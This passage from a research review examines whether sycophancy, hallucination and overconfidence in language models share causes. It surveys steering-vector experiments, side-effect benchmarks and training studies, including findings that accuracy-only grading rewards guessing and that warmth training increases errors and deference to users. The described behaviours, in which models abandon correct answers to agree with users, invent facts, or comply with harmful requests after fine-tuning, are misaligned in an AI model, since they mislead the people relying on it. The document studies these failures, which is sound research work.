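The sycophancy and hallucination vectors could therefore be similar because both contain a direction for acting badly. Suppose the activations hold three numbers, for playing a bad assistant, agreeing with the user and inventing facts. Sycophantic responses average (1, 1, 0), hallucinated ones (1, 0, 1), and honest ones (0, 0, 0). The two persona vectors then have a cosine of

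$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

All of that similarity comes from the model playing a role. Adding either vector would make it act like a bad assistant, and a judge might then rate its answers as more sycophantic and more hallucinated. When nobody has asked the model to misbehave, the first number could be zero, and the two failures would have nothing in common.

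The same problem would affect fine-tuning experiments. If a model trained on invented facts also became more sycophantic, it might have learned to be a bad assistant in general.

One control is to extract vectors for other traits, such as humour, which should reflect acting out a trait without bad behaviour, and rudeness, which should reflect both. If the sycophancy and hallucination vectors were no more similar to each other than to the humour and rudeness vectors, their similarity would be poor evidence of a specific common cause.

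### Where the vectors come from

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour, but not hallucination, from 17 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. A model at this stage doesn't follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the description.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from pre-training still steered the finished chat model. The sycophancy vector therefore begins as a representation of a type of character in text, long before human raters reward agreement. This fits the idea that persona vectors partly represent playing a character. These results don't show whether the chat model uses the vector when it gives in to a user without being steered.

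On a two-dimensional map of the four trait vectors, the evil and rudeness vectors moved in parallel during training, while the sycophancy vector stayed close to where it began. This is some evidence against a single direction for all bad behaviour, but such a map discards most of the vectors' dimensions.

In the same study, the earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final vectors for the same traits, yet they already worked for steering. So even if the sycophancy and hallucination vectors had a cosine of only 0.3, steering with one could still strongly affect the other behaviour.

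In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extracted sycophancy, hallucination and evil vectors from Llama-3.1-8B by the same method. They compared each vector with the features of a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models. Among the 131,072 features, the closest match to each vector had a cosine similarity of 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination.

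The squared cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along a feature. Each vector's closest feature therefore accounts for about 14% of it for sycophancy and 7% for hallucination. Both vectors could be mixtures of many features, and they could share some of those features. Comparing the features that make up the two vectors would be more informative than comparing each vector with its closest feature.

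The researchers also used the crosscoder to translate the sycophancy vector into Qwen3-8B, using the dictionary entries that the two models share. The translated vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, so at least part of what the vector represents is common to two separately developed models.

### A benchmark for side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built SteeringControl (later renamed SteeringSafety), a benchmark that measures what else changes when researchers steer a model against one problem. They mainly tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered against hallucination, among other targets, and measured sycophancy as a side effect. They did not steer against sycophancy or measure confidence.

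Two scores summarise the results. Effectiveness is the share of the remaining failures that steering removes, averaged over the set $B$ of target behaviours:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \frac{y_b^{\text{steered}} - y_b}{1 - y_b}$$

Here $y_b$ is the share of good responses before steering. If it rises from 0.40 to 0.55, effectiveness is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes on a set $D$ of datasets that the steering did not target:

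$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Squaring treats improvements and damage alike, so Siu and colleagues also calculated how much of the squared change was harmful. The table shows the side effects of steering against hallucination:

| Behaviours measured | Entanglement (percentage points) | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 90% |
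| Social behaviours, including sycophancy | 4.2 | 62% |
| Misconceptions and distorted rewriting | 3.1 | 61% |
| Social bias | 2.9 | 83% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 | 70% |

Moral judgement changed more than the social behaviours did, which looks more like a general disturbance than a special connection between hallucination and sycophancy. If there were such a connection, we might expect the social behaviours to change most.

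The social score is also an imprecise measure of sycophancy, because it includes favouring the developer's own products, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation. A score of 4 could mean that all four behaviours improved by 4 points, or that sycophancy worsened by 8 points and the others didn't change. The sycophancy test had 110 prompts, so one response changes the result by almost a percentage point. GPT-4o judged whether each response reinforced the user's "echo chambers and filter bubbles", which is closer to opinion sycophancy than to giving in on a fact.

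A larger problem is that the steering left most hallucinations in place. Siu and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each method by testing them on validation questions. The table gives the highest share of answers without a hallucination that any method achieved there, with the benchmark's standard limit on disruption to ordinary responses:

| Model | No invented facts | Faithful to supplied text |
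|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.5% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.5% | 61.7% |

After steering, more than 85% of the answers to the factual questions were still hallucinated. Because the steering barely affected hallucination, sycophancy might have changed little even if the two failures shared a mechanism.

### Different side effects from the same target

The five steering methods extract and apply directions differently, and they can have different side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B against inventing facts, principal component analysis (PCA) made the model more faithful to supplied documents and improved some of the social behaviours, while contrastive activation addition (CAA) made it less faithful to documents. The two vectors had the same strength setting and acted only two layers apart.

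CAA rewrites the examples as multiple-choice questions, then takes the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers. PCA pools both kinds of example and takes the direction along which their activations vary most. Suppose correctness shifts the first number in the activations by 2, while hesitant wording shifts the second by 10. The CAA direction would then mainly change the first number, and the PCA direction the second. If correct answers were slightly more hesitant, steering towards hesitation might still reduce hallucination, but it would have the side effects of a change in tone.

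The chosen strengths are another reason not to treat these vectors as simple directions for truth. When CAA was used against answers that depart from supplied text, the best strength in all three models was −3. CAA's vector points from incorrect answers towards correct ones, so a negative strength pushes the models towards the incorrect answers.

The dataset may help explain this, because its questions require opposite behaviours. Some supply a false passage that the model should follow, while others supply a passage that contradicts itself or lacks the answer, which the model should notice. A vector that makes a model follow false passages might also make it follow a user's false claim. The faithfulness steering in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* had a similar drawback when the supplied text was misleading. Steering that reduces hallucination by making the model follow the supplied passage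 could therefore increase sycophancy, even when it works as intended.

Steering can also reduce one kind of hallucination while increasing another. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama towards better moral judgement, two of the methods made it more faithful to documents but also made it invent more facts. Anyone claiming that hallucination and sycophancy rise or fall together therefore needs to specify the kind of hallucination.

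The side effects also depend on when the vector is active. Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering, which adds a vector only when the activations resemble those for the target task. It generally reduced hallucination more than constant steering did, with only slightly larger side effects. When they removed the limit on disruption but kept steering constantly, the side effects grew greatly in most cases, often more than doubling. Some cross-effects may therefore come from steering conversations that didn't need it, rather than from anything the failures share.

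### A hallucination vector that mainly changed refusals

Researchers can subtract a persona vector while a model runs. In preventative steering, they instead add the vector while the model trains on bad examples and remove it afterwards. Suppose the examples require a value of 5 along the sycophancy direction. Ordinary training would change the weights until they produced 5. If the researchers add 5 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the value returns to 0 when they remove the vector.

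Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this method on three models. They trained each model on sycophantic or hallucinated examples while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured how strongly the model showed the trait and how often it complied with harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. Before any steering, the trained models scored 89–100% for the trait they had learned. The arrows in the table show the change from strength 0 to strength 3:

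| Training data and vector | Model | Harmful compliance | Trait score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

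The hallucination vector changed harmful compliance by 39 to 85 percentage points and hallucination by much less. Most of the change in compliance came at steering strengths of 1.25 or below, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. The sycophancy vector usually reduced sycophancy more and had small, inconsistent effects on compliance. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on HarmBench ended where it began, but compliance on another set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%.

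The hallucination results are mixed evidence for the over-compliance hypothesis, which holds that inventing an answer and helping with a harmful request come from the same tendency. Models trained on hallucinated answers complied with harmful requests far more often than models trained on sycophantic ones, and the hallucination vector largely reversed this. But if the vector had restored a general willingness to decline, hallucination should have fallen too, and in Llama it remained at 94.6%.

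Another possible explanation is that the training examples directly rewarded hallucination, so training would have kept adjusting the weights until the model hallucinated, even with the vector in place. The examples did not reward harmful compliance, which was probably a by-product, so a small change to the training could remove it while leaving hallucination almost intact.

Tang and colleagues note that much of the vector's effect may have been to counteract damage from the fine-tuning. They did not measure harmful compliance in the original models, so the size of that damage is unknown. They ran each setting only once. They also report no control with random vectors, so the experiment does not rule out that adding any vector of the same length would have limited what the model learned.

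The study reports no hallucination scores for the sycophancy-steered models and no sycophancy scores for the hallucination-steered ones, although it had vectors and scoring methods for both. Reporting these scores could have provided a direct test of the link between sycophancy and hallucination.

### Less sycophancy without a sycophancy vector

A steering vector can also reduce sycophancy without being built from examples of it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared existing vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic, with a CAA vector built from about 2,000 questions with sycophantic and honest answers. Each role vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant.

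The tests used 300 questions in which a user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. The researchers measured the log-odds of the matching answer. In Gemma 2 27B, the vectors for a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge reduced the log-odds on average 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did. In Qwen 3 32B, they reduced them 98% as much.

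The result for Qwen looks weaker when compared with the effect of random vectors. At the strength used for the roles, random vectors reduced the log-odds by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The reductions from the three roles were 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than that average, so an average random vector had between a third and almost half of their effect. In Gemma, random vectors reduced the log-odds by only 0.15, and the reductions from the roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations larger.

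The role vectors were almost perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, the three role vectors pointed slightly towards sycophancy or were neutral, yet adding them made the model less sycophantic. Their effect in Gemma therefore can't come from their component along the sycophancy vector.

The two kinds of vector could still share a mechanism. In the earlier example where a model adds the pull of the user's opinion to its own assessment, the sycophancy vector could lower the pull and the sceptic vector could lower the assessment. The vectors would be perpendicular, but both would act through the same final step.

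A role's name was a poor predictor of its vector's effect. Vectors for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator did not reliably increase agreement. Adding the vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to subtract them to reduce it. These results don't fit an account in which sycophancy is simply the opposite of a critical character.

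To check whether steering had made the models disagree with everything, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases with the sceptic, judge or sycophancy vector, and also without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, three cases were unclear.

This is reassuring but weak evidence about factual errors. Sixteen correct answers out of 16 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%. The published example, the claim that water is a chemical element, is also easy to correct. The unsteered model made no mistakes on these questions, so steering could not have improved its score. The test also included no questions on which Qwen was likely to invent facts.

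### Which pairs researchers have tested

The table combines these results with experiments from earlier sections. "Untested" means that none of the studies covered here reports a result.

| Steered against | Effect on sycophancy | Effect on hallucination | Effect on overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Target | Barely tested: no errors on 16 simple claims in Qwen 3 32B (Kelkar and colleagues) | Untested |
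| Hallucination or falsehood | Mixed: about the same share of correct answers abandoned in Gemma-3-4B (Genadi and colleagues); small changes in a wider group of social behaviours in three models (Siu and colleagues); generally less giving in when H-Neurons were weaker, in six models (Gao and colleagues) | Target | Untested |
| Overconfidence | Untested | Confident errors fell by about 30% in four models, partly through refusals and partly through hedging (Ji and colleagues) | Target |

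The most evidence is on how steering against hallucination affects sycophancy, but the three results come from different interventions. Truthful steering made answers more accurate, the benchmark's steering left most hallucinations in place, and H-Neuron scaling barely changed factual errors in later tests. So only the truthful steering experiment shows what happens to sycophancy when a model clearly becomes more truthful, and it did not follow the same questions before and after steering.

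Researchers could fill most of the gaps with existing vectors by scoring every steered model on all three failures. They would need questions on which each failure is common, because the original models that Tang and colleagues tested scored only 4–34% for sycophancy and hallucination, which leaves little room to detect a further fall. Researchers would also need to steer strongly enough to change the targeted failure, since otherwise a lack of side effects might mean only that the steering had failed. They would also need to compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length.

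## Whether training against one failure changes the others

Unlike steering, which changes a model only while it runs, training changes its weights. If training against one failure also reduces another, the two may share a mechanism, but the same training can also change separate components. Training experiments are therefore better evidence about shared causes than about shared circuits.

### Why predicting text produces false facts

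The best-developed account of a training cause concerns hallucination. Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks: generating true statements, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task if a researcher counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that a calibrated model that judges badly must also generate errors:

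$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges in a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false responses available, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. A question about one person's birthday has 364 false answers and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. If a perfectly calibrated model ($\delta = 0$) misjudges 10% of the test statements, at least 19% of its output is false.

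$\delta$ is the difference between the share of training text to which the model gives a probability above the threshold and the corresponding share of the model's own output. Next-word prediction pushes $\delta$ towards zero because, if the two shares differed, the model could predict text better just by scaling the above-threshold probabilities up or down.

Birthdays are hard to judge because they follow no pattern. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already shown that a calibrated model can be expected to hallucinate on such facts at a rate close to the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training data. Their proof uses a statistical rule for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training data contain 100,000 birthday statements, 20,000 of them about people whose birthdays appear only once. About 20% of any further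 birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays weren't in the training data. A calibrated model gives dates for such people about as often as real text does, but it has to guess, so nearly all those dates are false.

The 2025 version extends this result to models that answer prompts and to training text that includes "I don't know". The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. The guaranteed minimum error rate is slightly below the share of facts that appear only once in training. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, with a share of 20%, the minimum is about 18%.

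This doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly, such as published papers, yet models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people, which certainly appeared more than once in training text. Hallucination alone therefore seems to have more than one cause in training.

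The proof also implies that a base model that makes no errors must be poorly calibrated, in the sense of having a large $\delta$. For instance, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" states nothing false but predicts ordinary text badly. Training that removes hallucinations can therefore worsen this kind of calibration without making a model overconfident. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but that comparison doesn't show whether a change in hallucination caused the decline.

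### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know but, as mentioned earlier, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

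Answering has a higher expected score than declining when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. With no penalty, that threshold is zero. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points raise it to 50%, 75% and 90%.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | −0.96 | −2.92 | −8.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
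| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Expected score for answering. Declining scores 0.*

A model with one chance in fifty of guessing Edwin Tarrow's birthday correctly should guess if nobody penalises errors, but decline under any of the three penalties. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, which uses language models to grade replies to real users, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

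Developers who choose models by accuracy therefore have an incentive to keep the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare them, so their work doesn't show how large the effect is.

The same incentive discourages sycophancy when a user suggests a wrong answer and the model knows the right one, because right-or-wrong grading gives a point only for the right answer. Accuracy-based training could therefore increase hallucination while reducing factual sycophancy. Its effect on stated confidence is less clear, because a grader who looks only at the answer does not score a claim such as "99% certain".

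### What declining costs

Two OpenAI models show how much of a difference in hallucination can come from willingness to decline. Kalai and colleagues gave o4-mini and the later GPT-5-mini the 4,326 factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA, first as they stood and then with an instruction that only right answers would earn credit:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
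| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini made about a quarter as many errors without the instruction, but the two models performed almost identically with it. GPT-5-mini had learned hardly any more of the facts, so nearly all of its advantage came from declining to answer, which a one-sentence instruction could reverse. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's decision to answer can change separately from its knowledge.

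Many other things changed between these two releases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training a model to decline. It also doesn't measure sycophancy or stated confidence. Even if developers reported rates of all three failures for every release, two unrelated failures would move in the same direction about half the time between any two models. General improvements in knowledge could also make all three less frequent. A trend across releases would be informative only over many models and after accounting for how much each model knows.

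Kalai and colleagues also tested a way of making existing models decline more often. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. In February 2026 they applied this check to four commercial models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
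| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

*Error rates follow from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1, and so carry some rounding.*

Although the check removed more wrong answers than right ones in every model, it lowered their accuracy scores. The check involved no training, but a model trained to decline whenever its answers vary would probably face the same trade-off.

The experiment also measured a form of overconfidence. When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for errors, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They generally declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. By answering, they implied more certainty than their accuracy justified. Hallucination and overconfidence are almost the same when measured this way, because both consist of answering when the chance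 of being right is too low.

Training a model to decline to answer questions when its confidence is low could also make it look less sycophantic, without changing how it responds to objections at any given level of confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, 60 with high confidence and 40 with low confidence. When a user objects, it abandons 10% of the high-confidence answers and 50% of the low-confidence ones, for a total of 26. If training makes it decline the 40 low-confidence questions, it abandons 6 of the remaining 60 answers, so the overall rate falls from 26% to 10%.

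### When sycophancy appears in training

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like agreement. Yang and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues found that humans, and the preference models developers train on human choices, often prefer a well-written sycophantic response. This is evidence of a pressure towards sycophancy, but Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in finished models was present before preference training began.

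The measurements cover three open models whose developers released a version from each training stage. The models first went through instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, and then preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Behaviour | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
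|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
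| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The first test covers factual sycophancy on mathematical and medical questions, under objections that escalate from a bare denial to a citation. The second covers opinions, where a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. The third covers replies to people seeking advice, such as those that validate the user's feelings or avoid giving direct guidance.

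From the base model to the final one, factual sycophancy fell in all three families while the other two kinds rose, which is further reason not to treat the three kinds as one failure. The base models' scores may be misleading, though, because a model that hasn't learned to hold a conversation may drop a correct answer for reasons other than deference. In SmolLM3, factual sycophancy also fell to 24.5% at an intermediate stage before instruction tuning more than doubled it.

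Yang and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy by measuring how strongly samples from each training dataset activated a sycophancy direction. In two of the three model families, preference data scored no higher per example than instruction data. The models also trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during instruction tuning as during preference tuning, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family came from instruction tuning.

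However, the number of examples doesn't measure their influence. Preference training rewards the difference between two responses, and in all three families the preferred responses scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. The pressure that Sharma and colleagues described was therefore present, even if it had little effect on these models. Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier, because other language models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the instruction data.

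OLMo 3's opinion sycophancy rose by 11.7 percentage points in the last training stage, the largest increase in that model, even though the stage rewards checkable answers rather than pleasing ones. Its reward scheme resembles the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. If learning to guess and learning to agree had a common cause at this stage, hallucination should have risen too, but the study measured only sycophancy. In Tülu 3, the equivalent stage raised opinion sycophancy by only 1.5 points.

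Preference training may reduce hallucination while increasing sycophancy. Kalai and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which preference training made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters who prefer answers that agree with them may still prefer true statements when their own opinions aren't involved.

### The argument that the two failures are formally identical

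Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that sycophancy and hallucination are mathematically the same problem, in which a learner mistakes a visible substitute for the real goal.

For sycophancy, the model chooses between agreeing with the user and being honest. Raters approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of honesty with probability $p_H$. The learner doesn't estimate these separately. It assumes that if agreement earns approval with probability $\theta$, honesty earns it with probability $1-\theta$, as if the two were opposite ends of one scale. If it agrees a share $\pi$ of the time, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its experience is

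$$\theta^* = \pi\, p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

The learner then agrees if $\theta^*$ is above 0.5 and is honest if it is below.

Suppose raters approve of honesty 80% of the time and agreement 60% of the time. A learner that estimated each rate separately would choose honesty, but the learner with the single scale may not, because its choice depends on where it started. If it has always agreed, $\theta^*$ is 0.6 and it keeps agreeing, whereas if it has always been honest, $\theta^*$ is 0.2 and it stays honest. It moves toward agreement when more than 75% of its responses have been agreement, and toward honesty when the share is lower. Xu and colleagues show that honesty is the only possible long-run outcome when raters approve of it more than half the time and approve of agreement less than half the time. When both rates are below half, the learner switches back and forth.

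They then replace "agreeing" with "a fluent falsehood" and "honest" with "a truthful answer". Every equation stays the same, so every result carries over. They assume, but do not measure, that reward models often favour polished and confident answers even when these are wrong.

The two choices have identical equations because they are described in the same way. Any decision between a tempting substitute and a real goal would fit these equations if the learner put both on one scale, and Xu and colleagues also apply them to a simple form of deception. Even with identical equations, a model could learn one value of $\theta$ for agreement and another for fluency, and store them in different components. Raters might punish wrong agreement but still reward confident inventions, and training would then remove the first failure and keep the second.

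If the two failures really shared a cause, the model would use a single value of $\theta$ for both failures, something like a belief that pleasing answers earn approval. This could be tested by penalizing only agreement, which should also reduce invention on questions where the user has expressed no view. If each failure had its own $\theta$, invention would stay the same.

Xu and colleagues did not test whether training against one failure changes the others. They had six models choose repeatedly between agreement and honesty in response to queries that contained factual errors, and they set the rewards for each choice. The models learned only from a record of their recent choices and rewards in the prompt, so their weights never changed. They behaved largely as predicted, and were reliably honest only when honesty usually earned a reward and agreement usually didn't. They switched most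 when neither usually earned a reward. But a model could produce much of this pattern without confusing honesty with the opposite of agreement, by repeating whatever had just earned a reward and switching when a choice earned none.

### Training for warmth

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that one kind of training can worsen two failures. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each one with its original version.

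Warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions, even when the user expressed no opinion or emotion:

| Questions | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The average increase in errors was 7.4 points. When the user also stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Warmth does seem to have increased sycophancy, but by less than 11 points, because around two thirds of that gap was present even when the user stated no belief to agree with.

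The gap between warm and original models also varied with the user's emotion. It was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. This suggests that the training had a more specific effect than general damage.

A control experiment supports that reading. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. So neither the conversations nor training itself can explain the warm models' errors. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

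The extra errors on trivia are the closest to hallucination, because those questions contain no misconception to endorse. The warm models seem to have made these errors despite knowing the answers, rather than out of ignorance. They did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, apart from Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. If the warm models had forgotten facts, MMLU scores should have dropped in more of them. But MMLU has different questions in a different format, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Asking the original and warm versions the same trivia question many times would show whether the warm version could still produce the right answer.

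Several internal changes could produce these results. Training may have strengthened a tendency to satisfy the user, as the over-compliance hypothesis proposes, which would affect both answers to trivia questions and responses to mistaken beliefs. It may have moved the model towards a character who is kind but careless with facts. Or it may have changed two separate components, one that weighs the user's beliefs and one that retrieves facts. Ibrahim and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

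One of their tests seems to count against over-compliance. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models, whereas amplifying H-Neurons, the neurons linked to both false answers and compliance, generally made models more willing to help with such requests. However, the researchers had included refusals in the warm models' training conversations so that the models would not unlearn them, which could have preserved refusal even if compliance had otherwise increased.

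The study reports no measure of confidence, so it connects only sycophancy and hallucination. Training for warmth made both worse, but the study doesn't show that reducing one would reduce the other. Training a model to resist mistaken users might reduce sycophancy and leave its errors on trivia unchanged.

### Training for calibration and resistance

Training a model to state accurate confidence could have little effect on hallucination, because it could achieve near-perfect calibration without removing any false statements. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, and so has a calibration error of zero. They also describe one that gives only right answers, again with 0% confidence, which has the worst possible calibration error.

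Better calibration might still affect how a model responds to users. If the model correctly states 60% confidence instead of 99%, it contradicts itself less when it later backs down, but it may back down just as often. A test would need to control for initial log-odds in the same way as the steering experiment proposed earlier.

Training against sycophancy carries a different risk, which is that a model can stop giving in to mistaken users by ignoring all users, including those who correct its hallucinations. Yang and colleagues took their factual test from a benchmark that can detect this, because it counts changes from wrong answers to right ones separately from changes from right to wrong. Training should reduce the changes from right to wrong without reducing the changes from wrong to right. Half the examples in Pandey's training data rewarded agreement with a user who was right, which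 gives some protection against the risk. Shapira and colleagues found that prompting models with instructions against sycophancy also made them follow reliable sources less often, which suggests that such protection is needed.

A direct experiment would train three copies of one model: one to decline questions it can't answer, one to state calibrated confidence, and one to reject wrong objections while accepting right ones. A fourth copy, trained on the same conversations with the rewards shuffled, would serve as a control. Scoring every copy on all three failures, with the same questions, would show which improvements carry over to the other failures.

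To find out whether an improvement carries over through a shared circuit, researchers could then patch between models, replacing the output of an attention head or feed-forward block in the original with the output of the same part in the copy trained to reject wrong objections. This is possible because the copies have the same architecture. If replacing the same few parts both reduced sycophancy and kept the original model from inventing birthdays, the two improvements would depend on common components. If sycophancy and invention responded to different parts, the training would have changed two mechanisms.
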